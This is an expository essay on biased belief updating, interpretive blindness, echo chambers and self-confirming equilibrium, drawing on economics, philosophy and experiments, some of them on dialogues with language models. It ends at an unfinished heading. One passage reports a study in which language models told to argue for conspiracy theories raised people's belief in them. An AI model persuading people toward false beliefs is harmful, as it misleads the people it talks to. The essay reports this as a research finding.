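Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, call the mistake *hypothesis-based filtering*. In their example, a teacher marking an unclear exam answer reasonably considers how well the student usually understands the material, but then mistakenly treats the resulting grade as further evidence of the student's ability. They also retell a story from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience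 had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted all the earlier cases in the same way and counted each as a confirmation.

Asher and Paul describe the loop more generally, using a number they call the *index of bias* to set how much each reading strengthens the belief behind it. A jury starts by giving a type a probability of 0.5. If it keeps reading the conversation in that type's favour, the probability after j turns is 0.5 + ε + ε² + … + εʲ, where the index ε is at most 1/4. With ε at 1/4, the probability rises to 0.75 after one turn and 0.81 after two, then levels off at about 0.83. (Asher and Paul give 0.875 for the second turn, which does not follow from their formula.) They chose this rule to describe the pattern and did not derive it from Bayes's rule, so it illustrates the loop but does not explain it.

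### How much misreading it takes

Rabin and Schrag worked out when misreading can make a learner certain of something false. Their learner begins with even odds on two hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals, each pointing to the true hypothesis with probability θ, where θ is more than one half. The learner reads every signal that supports the hypothesis they currently favour correctly, but misreads a signal that contradicts it as support with probability q. They don't know that they misread signals, and they apply Bayes's rule to what they think they saw.

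A learner who currently favours the false hypothesis will see apparent support for it in two cases. The signal may really be misleading, which has probability 1 − θ, or it may be accurate and the learner may misread it, which has probability qθ. If apparent support comes more than half the time, the learner's confidence tends to grow. The condition is

(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2, or equivalently q > (θ − 1/2)/θ

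If signals are right three times in four, a learner who misreads less than a third of the signals that contradict their current belief will eventually abandon the false hypothesis if they start to believe it. Above that rate, some learners never do. At a misreading rate of one half, for example, the model implies that about 13% of learners become permanently convinced of the false hypothesis and the rest of the true one, depending largely on the early signals.

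The same bias can make people less confident than they should be. Suppose a teacher long thought that Bart was smarter than Marta and has only just changed their mind. The teacher probably misread signs of Marta's ability before then, so the evidence that she is smarter is stronger than the teacher realises.

Rabin and Schrag assume the misreading without explaining it, whereas Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, trace it to limited memory. In their model, some signals clearly favour A, some clearly favour B, and some are ambiguous. The learner must use their current belief to interpret each ambiguous signal as it arrives, and remembers only the interpretation. Fryer and colleagues call this *double updating*.

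In one example, two learners start with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 for A. Clear signals are right two times in three, so each one doubles or halves the odds of A. Both learners see the same eight rounds, which include three signals for A, one for B and three ambiguous ones. Each remembers the ambiguous signals as support for the view it already favours, and their probabilities end at 96/97 and 1/7. If both had remembered those signals as ambiguous, they would have ignored them and moved to 12/13 and 4/7, so both would have favoured A, which is true in this example.

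Suppose that signals are right with probability p before any become ambiguous, and that a share π of them do. A learner who always follows their current belief can become certain of the wrong state if

π > (p − 1/2)/p

This is Rabin and Schrag's condition with π in place of q, because an ambiguous signal that the learner always reads to suit the current belief has the same effect as a misread contrary signal. When p is two thirds, the condition holds if more than a quarter of the signals are ambiguous.

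Learners can protect themselves by sometimes reading ambiguous signals against their current belief. If p is two thirds and half the signals are ambiguous, they will learn the truth as long as they follow that belief less than two thirds of the time when a signal is ambiguous. This makes them less accurate in the short run, since the current belief is often right. Fryer and colleagues show that a patient learner who interprets ambiguous signals at random for a long initial period, and only then follows their belief, does almost as well as someone who knew the truth all along. An impatient learner does best to follow their belief from the start, despite the risk of never learning the truth.

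### Evidence from experiments

A 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross, described by Rabin and Schrag, comes close to a direct test. Seventy undergraduates judged the school skills of a nine-year-old girl. Some learned that her parents were graduates with white-collar jobs and saw her playing in a well-off neighbourhood. Others learned that her parents had blue-collar jobs and no college education, and saw her playing in a poor one. Half of each group then estimated her reading level in school grades, and the averages were 4.29 for the well-off background and 3.90 for the poor one. The other half first watched a video of her answering questions with mixed success. Both groups saw the same video, but their average estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

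Rabin and Schrag think Darley and Gross's experiment is better evidence than a well-known study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same research and disagreed even more afterward. Those two groups already disagreed, and may always have judged such research differently. Darley and Gross created the difference in belief in groups that were otherwise alike.

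Fryer and colleagues ran a larger version of the death penalty study with 608 people recruited online. Participants gave their opinions on whether the death penalty deters murder and whether human activity causes rising temperatures. They then read six summaries of real research on each question, two leaning each way and two in between. After each summary they rated which side it supported, and at the end they gave their opinions again. The ratings leaned toward participants' prior beliefs, with a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between people at opposite ends of the range of opinion. More than half of the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one question.

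The link between belief and interpretation is the stronger result. It remained about the same size when the researchers controlled for gender, education, income and political affiliation. The count of people who moved away from the average is harder to interpret, because each participant had two chances to be counted and some would have been counted because of random changes of mind. Opinions as a whole became significantly more spread out on climate change, but not on the death penalty.

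Deciding how far to trust a financial adviser is closer to judging a speaker's honesty than evaluating a research summary is. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) studied such decisions in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*. Their results support models in which people have limited memory and use unclear signals to confirm what they already think. Almost two thirds of the participants made choices that fitted such a model.

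### When opposite conclusions are rational

People's beliefs can rationally diverge after they hear the same evidence. What the evidence implies about a hypothesis often depends on the answer to some other question, and people who disagree about that answer can reasonably draw opposite conclusions. Fryer and colleagues cite models of this kind by Andreoni and Mylovanov and by Benoît and Dubra.

Sheehan's reply is a good example. Suppose his office has one of two policies. If the policy is to ignore false rumours, an honest spokesman repeats the sentence with probability 0.9, and a dishonest one, who would rather issue a false denial, with probability 0.3. If the policy is never to lie on the record, an honest spokesman usually just denies the story, so he repeats the sentence with probability 0.3 and a dishonest one with probability 0.9. Two listeners agree on these probabilities, and both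 start at 0.5 on Sheehan's honesty. One is 80% sure that the office ignores false rumours, and the other is 80% sure that it avoids outright lies. After Sheehan repeats the sentence once, the first listener's trust in him rises to 0.65 and the second's falls to 0.35. Neither listener has counted any evidence twice, and the opposite expectations of Asher and Paul's two juries could have a similarly reasonable origin.

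Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can really rule out such an explanation, because participants may always have other beliefs that would justify their answers. Darley and Gross's students, for instance, may have had views about how children from different backgrounds behave when tested.

Still, the two processes have different effects. In the example with the office policies, the trusting listener's trust levels off and never goes above 0.8, however often Sheehan repeats himself, because the listener cannot tell from the replies whether he is an honest man in an office that ignores rumours or a dishonest one in an office that avoids lies. A listener who counts readings as evidence keeps moving towards certainty. The order of the evidence also matters to such a listener. Fryer and colleagues show that moving the clear signals for B to the front of a sequence can reverse the final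 belief of someone who starts out only slightly in favour of A. A Bayesian who remembers every signal as it was would reach the same belief in either order, if the signals are independent given the truth.

Reasonable listeners can also settle their dispute by looking at how other spokesmen replied in cases where the truth later came out, provided those spokesmen are a fair sample. Someone who has forgotten that the replies were ambiguous may not realize there is anything to check.

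### The truth game

Asher and Paul ask, in *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation*, whether debate can correct biased interpretations. They start from a *persuasion game*, in which one player, Eloise, proposes a history of some facts and another, Abelard, attacks it. Eloise can revise the details as she goes. She wins if the share of good attacks she leaves unanswered eventually shrinks to zero. What counts as a good attack depends on the jury, so a prejudiced jury can reward a false history.

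A *truth game* is a persuasion game with a *disinterested* jury. Such a jury has symmetrical prior beliefs about the players and would reach the same verdict if they swapped roles and said the same things. It ignores insults and vague general doubts, and considers only the evidence and whether a history is consistent, coherent and able to explain and predict.

Asher and Paul also show that a jury whose prior is picked at random from a continuous range will almost surely be biased. Only a prior of exactly 0.5 counts as unbiased, and the chance of picking any exact number from a continuous range is zero. Since even a jury at 0.5001 counts as biased, the result doesn't show how large the bias is likely to be.

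Asher and Paul recognise that a fair jury is not enough, since Eloise's history may have a fatal flaw that neither Abelard nor the jury notices. They therefore assume that Abelard will eventually find any inconsistency, gap or false evidence. Real opponents are less helpful than Abelard. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) modelled a court that must choose between two interested parties' interpretations of the evidence but cannot perfectly tell which is more likely. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but benefits its party more if it does, so each party has a reason to exaggerate. As a result, the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation.

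The main result about truth games, as mentioned, is that two players with all the facts will eventually agree if both want the truth. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a similar result for people with the same prior. Asher and Paul's result does not need a common prior, but it requires both players to revise their beliefs by the same rule, and their agreement comes mostly from this shared rule.

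Under the rule, players must lower a claim's probability to one half or less if their evidence for it does not survive attack, and to zero if they cannot rebut the opponent's evidence against it. In the proof, either one player's attacks succeed and the other comes to agree, or neither has good evidence and both settle on equal probabilities.

Neither part of the rule follows from Bayes's theorem. When an opponent discredits a piece of evidence, a Bayesian goes back to the probability the claim had without it, which may be well above or below one half. Lowering a claim's probability to zero is even more dangerous, because a Bayesian can then never raise it again, even if the evidence against the claim turns out to be flawed.

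The proof also leaves out the most common kind of dispute, in which each side has some good evidence. If neither player can rebut the other's case, the second part of the rule, taken literally, requires each to give up their own history completely. With only two histories available, they would swap histories and still disagree. A Bayesian would weigh the two bodies of evidence against each other, but the rule doesn't provide for this. Asher and Paul do say that both players should lose a game in which neither can defeat the other's history, but that doesn't determine what the players should believe.

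Even when the players agree, they may not have found the truth. Asher and Paul suggest that a truth game leads to a notion of truth like the philosopher Charles Peirce's, as the best approximation that inquiry can attain. If the true history is defined as the one that survives every attack, the winner is true by definition. But a false history with the same observable consequences as the true one would survive the same attacks. Asher and Paul also mention an alternative in which the jury already has the true history and Eloise's version must come close to it. That would be a real test of truth, but no actual jury could apply it, because it wouldn't have the true history to compare with hers.

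The players also have to want the truth. A jury that wants to find out about the suits has no reason to agree with one that wants to see the senator defended, and according to Asher and Paul, each can be rational given its own aims.

Suppose the employer who never hires from school X debates a colleague who is equally sure that most applicants from X would do well. Neither has any evidence about X, so the rule moves both of them to one half. They now agree, though they have learned nothing about X. Their agreement may still be useful, because the employer now expects about 50% of applicants from X to succeed, which is as good as the record of other schools, and no longer has a reason to avoid hiring them. If the firm hires some of them, it will get data that could settle the question.

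## Learning from sources that also say whom to trust

In a truth game, the players hear each other's evidence. Most people, though, learn about distant events from a few news outlets, websites or acquaintances that often also tell them which other sources to believe. Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, argue that this can leave people unable to learn anything their trusted source omits or denies, a condition they call *interpretive blindness*. Their learner has to decide how far to believe a report whose meaning is clear, unlike Asher and Paul's juries, which had to decide what a spokesman meant.

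### Trust that grows with each report

Suppose a reader follows one news site for reports on the town's reservoir and has no way to test the water. In Asher and Hunter's terms, everything the site has published on the subject is a *body of testimony*, T. It grows in stages T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each including the earlier ones. The reader has several *evaluation hypotheses*, views about how trustworthy the site and its rivals are. Each hypothesis h assigns the testimony a number P(T | h) between 0 (untrustworthy) and 1 (trustworthy), and the reader assigns each hypothesis a probability.

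At each new stage, the reader first updates the probabilities of the hypotheses, then calculates a new degree of belief in the testimony by averaging the hypotheses' numbers, weighted by those new probabilities.

Asher and Hunter's example has two hypotheses. The first, h₁, treats the site as reliable and has a prior of 0.6. The second, h₂, treats it as unreliable and has a prior of 0.4. At every stage, P(T | h₁) is 0.8 and P(T | h₂) is 0.2. The reader's initial belief in the testimony is therefore

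0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

Each update multiplies the odds on h₁ by 0.8/0.2, which is 4:

| Updates | Odds on h₁ | Probability of h₁ | Belief in the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 0.857 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 24 to 1 | 0.960 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 96 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 384 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.80 |

Asher and Hunter report a belief of 0.74 at the second stage, after one update, but the calculation gives 0.71. They also write that the probability of h₁ reaches 1 by the fifth stage, when it is about 0.997 and only approaches 1 after that. The second error matters more, because no evidence can change the belief of a reader who gives h₁ a probability of exactly 1.

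Asher and Hunter call the process *bias hardening* and prove a general version. Suppose one hypothesis gives the testimony a probability above one half that grows with each stage, while every rival gives it a probability below one half that shrinks with each stage. The probability of the favoured hypothesis then tends to 1 and those of its rivals tend to 0, even if the reader never checks a report against the reservoir.

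### Counting the same report twice

The example uses 0.8 both as a measure of how far the reader should believe the site and as a likelihood, which should be the probability that the site would publish these reports if it were reliable. These can be very different. A careless site that wants to keep its readers may publish the same reassuring stories as a careful one, and the likelihood ratio is then close to 1, however believable the stories sound. A reader who cannot test the water has little basis for a ratio of 4.

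The reader here is like the cook who judged a kitchen scale by its own readings. Asher and Hunter think interpretive blindness differs from bad bootstrapping because their learner also considers rival hypotheses, which the evidence could in principle have favoured. But in their example every stage favours h₁ by the same factor, so the reader never sees anything that counts against the site.

The example also counts some evidence twice, because each stage includes the earlier ones. Somebody who discovered the site late and read only T₂ would update once, to odds of 6 to 1. A faithful reader who read T₁ and then T₂ has exactly the same information but ends up at 24 to 1. The likelihood ratio for T₂ is the ratio for T₁ multiplied by the ratio for whatever T₂ adds. Since the first two ratios are both 4, the third must be 1:

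4 = 4 × 1

With these numbers, the later additions are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the reader should stay at 0.857. If the stages were independent reports, each four times as probable from a reliable site as from an unreliable one, the rise to 0.96 and 0.99 would be correct, as ordinary learning about a source.

Asher and Hunter stress that belief can harden even if later stages only repeat earlier ones, as they often do on social media and rolling news. People may well react this way, but once a reader knows that the site reported clean water on Monday, the same report on Tuesday has a likelihood ratio of about 1. At most, it shows that the editors have not withdrawn the story, which is weak evidence if reliable editors correct their mistakes. Asher and Hunter present interpretive blindness as a natural consequence of Bayesian inference, but where it depends on repetition,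 it comes from misapplying Bayes's rule.

The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann showed in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) that many people make this mistake. Participants had to estimate an unknown number. Four computers each produced an independent estimate, and one group saw all four. Another group saw the first computer's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, who each averaged that estimate with one from a different computer. The second group knew how the reports were made, so they could have worked out the original four estimates.

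For example, if the computers' estimates are 40, 20, 20 and 20, their average is 25. The second group sees 40, 30, 30 and 30, which average 32.5, because every report includes the first estimate. Many participants took such reports more or less at face value, though others corrected for the overlap almost completely. People made the mistake much less when Enke and Zimmermann drew their attention to the underlying estimates. News readers have a harder task, since they usually have to guess which stories share an origin.

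### Treating silence as denial

Growing trust in one site does not by itself stop a reader from learning elsewhere. Asher and Hunter therefore add an assumption about what the site leaves out. Suppose that a local newspaper reports lead in the reservoir, and the site never mentions lead. A hypothesis h meets the assumption if, for any claim φ on the subject that T does not include or predict at any stage,

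P(φ | h) = 1 − P(T | h)

So the more trustworthy the site is according to h, the lower the probability h assigns to anything the site omits. In the example, h₁ gives the claim about lead a probability of 0.2, and a hypothesis on which the site was completely trustworthy would give it zero. Asher and Hunter call this condition *probability-wise model completeness*. They compare it to a rule in the programming language Prolog that treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. They reason that a reader who expects the site's coverage to become more and more complete will naturally think that anything still missing is irrelevant or false. An earlier version, *Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021), adds that someone who thinks a source is both accurate and complete has a rational justification for relying on it alone.

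Taken literally, the formula breaks the laws of probability. A site that never mentions lead omits both "there is lead" and "there is no lead", so h₁ would give each a probability of 0.2, although the two should sum to 1. The rule makes sense only for reports of events where coverage is nearly complete. A traveller can infer that no train leaves at three o'clock if the timetable doesn't list one, but few news sites are that complete.

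How much silence proves depends on how likely the source would be to report the event if it happened. Suppose a reader thinks the probability of lead in the water is 0.5, and that the editors would report lead with probability 0.9 if it were there. If they say nothing, the probability of lead falls to 0.09. If the water company is the site's main advertiser and the editors would report lead with a probability of only 0.1, their silence lowers the probability of lead only to 0.47. The assumption that silence means denial is therefore a strong claim about the editors, although Asher and Hunter call it "rather mild".

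Under this assumption, Asher and Hunter argue that the reader's belief in the newspaper, and in anything only the newspaper reports, tends to zero as trust in the site grows. If all the evidence for a hypothesis comes from the newspaper, the reader's probability for it never gets closer to the right value. This is their formal statement of interpretive blindness.

The last step of the proof relies on the limit. Bayes's rule is undefined for evidence with a probability of zero, so Asher and Hunter have the learner ignore it. At every stage before the limit, though, the probability is above zero, so the rule applies and the learner should update on the evidence, however improbable it is. Suppose the reader has reached odds of 96 to 1 on h₁ and then sees a trustworthy test that finds lead. If h₁ gives lead a probability of 0.2 and h₂ gives it 0.8, the odds fall to 24 to 1, which undoes one update.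 A few more findings like this would end the reader's trust in the site.

However, the reader has only the newspaper's word for the story, and will learn nothing from it if they think the newspaper would print it whether or not it was true. So at any stage a real reader reaches, growing confidence in the site is not enough to cause blindness, which also requires distrust of other sources.

### Algorithms that choose the testimony

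The 2021 version of the argument needs only the fact that people with little time have good reason to rely on a few sources. In 2022, Asher and Hunter added algorithms that choose what people read. They call an algorithm "Facebook-like" if it selects testimony so that at least one of the learner's hypotheses gives it a probability above one half, and so that this probability keeps growing. It does this by continuing the themes of what the learner has already chosen to read. Asher and Hunter suspect that real social media algorithms fit the definition, but say they have no proof.

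Such an algorithm can mislead a reader in two ways. It may keep the newspaper's reports out of the feed, which leaves the reader in the position of the employer who never hires from school X. And if it would pick out congenial stories from the site even if the site were unreliable, their appearance in the feed is no evidence that the site is reliable. A reader who knows how the feed works can allow for this, but Asher and Hunter think most readers do not know that "the epistemic deck is stacked" against them.

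### Sources that answer every attack

A sensible reader might also examine the evaluation hypotheses by asking whether the site is consistent, whether its predictions come true and whether other sources agree with it. A *hierarchical* Bayesian model can represent such checks. Its second-level hypotheses assign probabilities to the first-level ones, its third-level hypotheses to the second-level ones, and so on.

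Asher and Hunter reply that the reader needs a reason to accept these standards, and that the trusted source can supply reasons against them. When the newspaper reports lead in the water, the site's editors say the newspaper wants to sell water filters. When a critic points out that an independent laboratory confirmed the report, the editors say the newspaper paid for the test. When the critic defends the laboratory's methods, the editors attack the body that certified the laboratory.

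A body of testimony is *argumentatively complete* if it meets four conditions:

- It attacks any other body of testimony that contains a claim at odds with it.
- If a claim that does not count against it is missing at one stage, it includes that claim at the next.
- For any higher-level argument that undermines it, it supports a hypothesis at the next level up that gives that argument a probability of zero.
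- At least one chain of hypotheses, from the first level to the last, makes it fully trustworthy in the long run.

Asher and Hunter prove that a learner who updates only on such a body of testimony comes to believe it completely and to reject everything outside it. The model has a finite number of levels, and at each level the source can eliminate the hypotheses that would undermine it. Eventually, only hypotheses that favour the source have any probability left. The learner is then as blind as one who never made the higher-level checks.

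Asher and Hunter name the broadcasters Newsmax and One America News Network, and websites that promote the QAnon conspiracy theory, as real approximations. Their evidence is a newspaper column and a reporter's account of three weeks in a QAnon chat room, and they describe some of it as anecdotal. It shows that some sources attack their critics, but completeness requires the source to answer every criticism and the learner to find each answer so convincing that the criticism's probability drops to zero. A reader who thinks the editors' replies are right nine times in ten still gives the critics some probability, which later evidence can increase.

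The model also assumes that the source's testimony is consistent, but it is hard to answer every critic and stay consistent. For example, an editor who dismissed a laboratory last year may want to cite its results this year. A source may also be able to answer every attack because it is right. A well-tested scientific theory may come close to meeting all four conditions, and someone who trusts only its defenders will lose nothing by ignoring its opponents. Meeting the conditions is harmful when the source is wrong, but the reader cannot tell whether a source is wrong from the fact that it always has an answer.

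### Arguing with a blind learner

Asher and Hunter use a game to ask whether argument can free such a learner. An investigator proposes an evaluation hypothesis that supports an outside source, and a competent jury ensures that the investigator proposes only hypotheses that would help the learner. The learner can accept the proposal by giving it positive probability, or answer with a higher-level hypothesis that reduces the proposal's probability to zero. The investigator may then defend the proposal with a hypothesis at a still higher level, and so on.

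If the learner accepts a proposal, the investigator knows that the learner is not interpretively blind. But no number of refusals proves that the learner is blind, because the learner might accept the next proposal. Similarly, someone watching a computer program run can see it stop but cannot tell from a long wait that it never will.

The main result is that the investigator has no winning strategy against a learner who relies on an argumentatively complete source, because the source will always provide an answer eventually and the learner may always use it. Asher and Hunter conclude that it is impossible to free such a learner "by purely epistemic means". The theorem shows that no strategy is certain to succeed, but some attempts may still work. The learner may accept a good argument or leave the source for other reasons, such as losing interest in the community around it.

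The proof assumes that the learner accepts a hypothesis only if they have no argument against it, a premise Asher and Hunter call "knowledge first". This lets the trusted source rule out every alternative. Asher and Hunter consider the premise the weak point of the proof and replace it with a rule that discounts the source's attacks on its rivals. Suppose the reader gives 0.6 to a hypothesis that trusts the site completely and 0.4 to one that trusts the newspaper completely. Under the original premise, the site's next attack on the newspaper reduces the 0.4 to zero. Under the new rule, both hypotheses remain possible, and the investigator has a winning strategy.

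This result is about prevention because it applies to a reader who has not yet accepted enough from the site to rule out the newspaper. The reader also does not learn which source is right, because the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 until something else distinguishes the sources.

Bayes's rule already gives a reason to discount such attacks. An argumentatively complete source attacks everyone who disagrees with it, whether they are right or wrong, so its attack on the newspaper is no evidence against the newspaper. A reader who has noticed this pattern can ignore the attack itself and consider only whether the editors gave a good argument. The reader must judge that by something other than the editors' word.

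### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed community in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In an *epistemic bubble*, people do not hear some relevant voices, often by accident, as when someone's friends all read the same newspaper. In an *echo chamber*, people have learned to distrust everyone outside. Nguyen thinks that a bubble bursts easily once its members meet the information they were missing, but that the same information can strengthen an echo chamber. If a leader warns that outsiders will attack the group and they do, the leader seems to have made a successful prediction. (Outsiders would also criticise a dishonest leader, so the prediction has little value as evidence.)

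Asher and Hunter disagree with Nguyen about bubbles, though they agree that echo chambers are worse. In their model, a reader who has heard only one side soon trusts it so much that they reject contrary evidence when it arrives. Readers who also treat silence as denial come to distrust outside sources even if nobody has told them to, so a bubble turns into an echo chamber.

Nguyen expects people in a bubble to learn when they hear from outside, while Asher and Hunter expect them to reject what they hear. Both accounts imply that outside evidence will do little to change beliefs in an echo chamber. Nguyen suggests that a member may have to rebuild their beliefs without giving the group's views any special weight, and that someone they trust outside the group can help them start. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in the white nationalist movement and left it after a Jewish fellow student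 offered friendship and invitations to Sabbath dinners.

### Conversations with conspiracy believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) investigated whether earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had been too general. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a written conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. Many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect on people who believe conspiracy theories, since such theories often explain away whatever contradicts them.

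In June 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the study. Phelan reported that the researchers had found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses of these data include 2,044 believers and again show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

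Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the average reductions included the following:

| Version of the conversation | Reduction in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
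| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model persuades without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker, at about a third of the standard effect. Each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of about half the effect or more, so the other versions may also have been somewhat weaker. In the second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

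These results are hard to reconcile with widespread interpretive blindness. If distrust of outsiders protected the beliefs, a warning about the model's aim should have weakened the effect considerably. If believers already had answers to every criticism, those who had heard many counterarguments should have changed their minds less, but Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference. Even among people with low trust in AI, the effect was about 10.7 points. People who said the counterarguments they had heard before were weak did change their minds less, which fits the theory, but the statistical evidence for this is slight.

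*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which conversations with a model also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar effect among 1,224 people for beliefs tied to a very old prejudice.

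However, the participants were volunteers in online surveys and were not selected for relying on a single source. The most isolated believers may never take such a survey. In the second experiment, average belief after the standard conversation was still 66 out of 100, and only 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. Average belief could also fall even if some individuals were completely blind. The experiments therefore do not contradict Asher and Hunter's theorem, but they suggest that few of these believers met its conditions.

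People can revise one belief and keep the assumptions that led to it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations with a language model about conspiracy theories that were just forming after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in both cases. But a month after Kirk's death, people who had discussed it with the model were no less inclined than the control group to believe a conspiracy theory about a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower than the control group's, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for who returned to the follow-up.

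Openness to outside arguments doesn't always lead to the truth either. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. Models instructed to argue for the theory raised belief in it, and a later conversation with a model that corrected the claims reversed the increase.

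### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

The conversations lasted minutes and dealt with one belief. *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, published in 2025 by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, describes an experiment that changed people's main source of news for a month. Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of the conservative channel Fox News and very little of its rivals CNN and MSNBC. They recruited 763 people willing to switch for a few hours a week. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that these people were overwhelmingly strong conservatives who watched about 14 hours of Fox a week.

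Broockman and Kalla chose 304 of them at random and offered $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings from 31 August to 25 September 2020. The other 459 got no offer. The researchers explain in an interview with Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they paid only people who could answer questions about what CNN had shown, and that participants got 12.4 out of 15 right on average. Participants watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

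These viewers had negative views of CNN, and Trump had attacked its credibility for years. On Asher and Hunter's account, they should have rejected what they heard, but three days after the payments ended their beliefs differed from the control group's. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they were 6 points more likely to think that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to think that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer". Their attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly changed, and the researchers found no effect on how people voted.

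The experiment also measured the belief that silence means denial. People who had watched CNN disagreed 0.20 standard deviations more with the statement "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it". They had learned that Fox left things out, which a reader who treats silence as denial cannot learn in Asher and Hunter's model. They learned this from CNN even though their opinion of it did not improve.

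That last result differs from what *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* would suggest. Peterson and Kagalwala argue there that people dislike the other side's news outlets partly because they rarely see them and rely on inaccurate stereotypes, so exposure can improve their opinion.

The viewers had agreed before the random draw to watch CNN, so they may have been more open than other Fox viewers. Watching CNN also reduced the time they spent on Fox, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hearing new reports from that of hearing fewer of the old ones. On the whole, though, the results favour Nguyen's account of bubbles. Broockman and Kalla explain the results by what they call *partisan coverage filtering*, in which each channel reports mainly the facts that suit its side. CNN did this too, giving far less coverage than Fox to the agreements that Trump's government helped Israel reach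 with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Two months later, Lempinen reports, the viewers had almost entirely gone back to their old viewing habits and opinions. Kalla was more cautious, telling the Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many of the effects seemed to have disappeared. The viewers could learn from CNN when they watched it, but once the payments stopped, they chose Fox again and no longer saw the reports that had changed their minds.

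## Self-confirming equilibrium

The Fox viewers' beliefs led them to choose Fox, and what they saw there gave them little reason to change those beliefs. Game theorists call a stable state of this general kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Everyone makes the best choice given their beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything people observe, but they may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently.

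*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) gave the concept its name. Pierpaolo Battigalli had defined a similar concept, *conjectural equilibrium*, in 1987. The main difference is that Levine and Fudenberg's players observe the moves that others actually make, while Battigalli's may observe less, such as only their own winnings. Battigalli's broader version covers more of the cases that matter here, and economists now often call both versions self-confirming equilibrium.

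### A gambler who never tries black

In the simplest case, a single gambler repeatedly bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random, with replacement, from an urn. The urn holds 90 balls, some black, some green and some yellow. A winning bet pays one euro. The gambler never sees the ball and learns only whether the bet won.

There are in fact 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow, so black is the best bet. But the gambler habitually bets on green, which wins about 39% of the time. After thousands of bets, the gambler knows the share of green balls almost exactly. But a losing bet shows only that the ball was not green, so these bets don't reveal how the other 55 balls divide between black and yellow.

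Suppose the gambler thinks every number of black balls from 0 to 55 is equally likely. The expected number is then 27.5, and a bet on black seems to have a 31% chance of winning. Green looks better, so the gambler keeps betting on it and earns on average 11 cents less per bet than black would pay.

Battigalli and Lanzani (2016), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, state the general definition. Let σ\* be the true probabilities that govern the environment, here the real contents of the urn. An action a\* and a belief μ\* form a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

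- *Subjective best reply*: no other action has a higher expected payoff than a\* according to μ\*.
- *Confirmed belief*: μ\* gives a total probability of 1 to those hypotheses σ that predict the same long-run frequencies of observations as σ\* when the person does a\*.

The gambler meets both conditions. Every urn with 35 green balls produces the same record of wins and losses for someone who always bets on green, so all 56 possible divisions of the remaining balls are observationally equivalent to the truth. They would stop being equivalent if the gambler started betting on black. The learner's action therefore determines which hypotheses can be distinguished using the data.

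The gambler, like the employer who never hires from school X, draws no wrong conclusion from the data. A gambler who could see the colour of each ball would soon bet on black, whatever colour they started with.

### The comparison with Nash equilibrium

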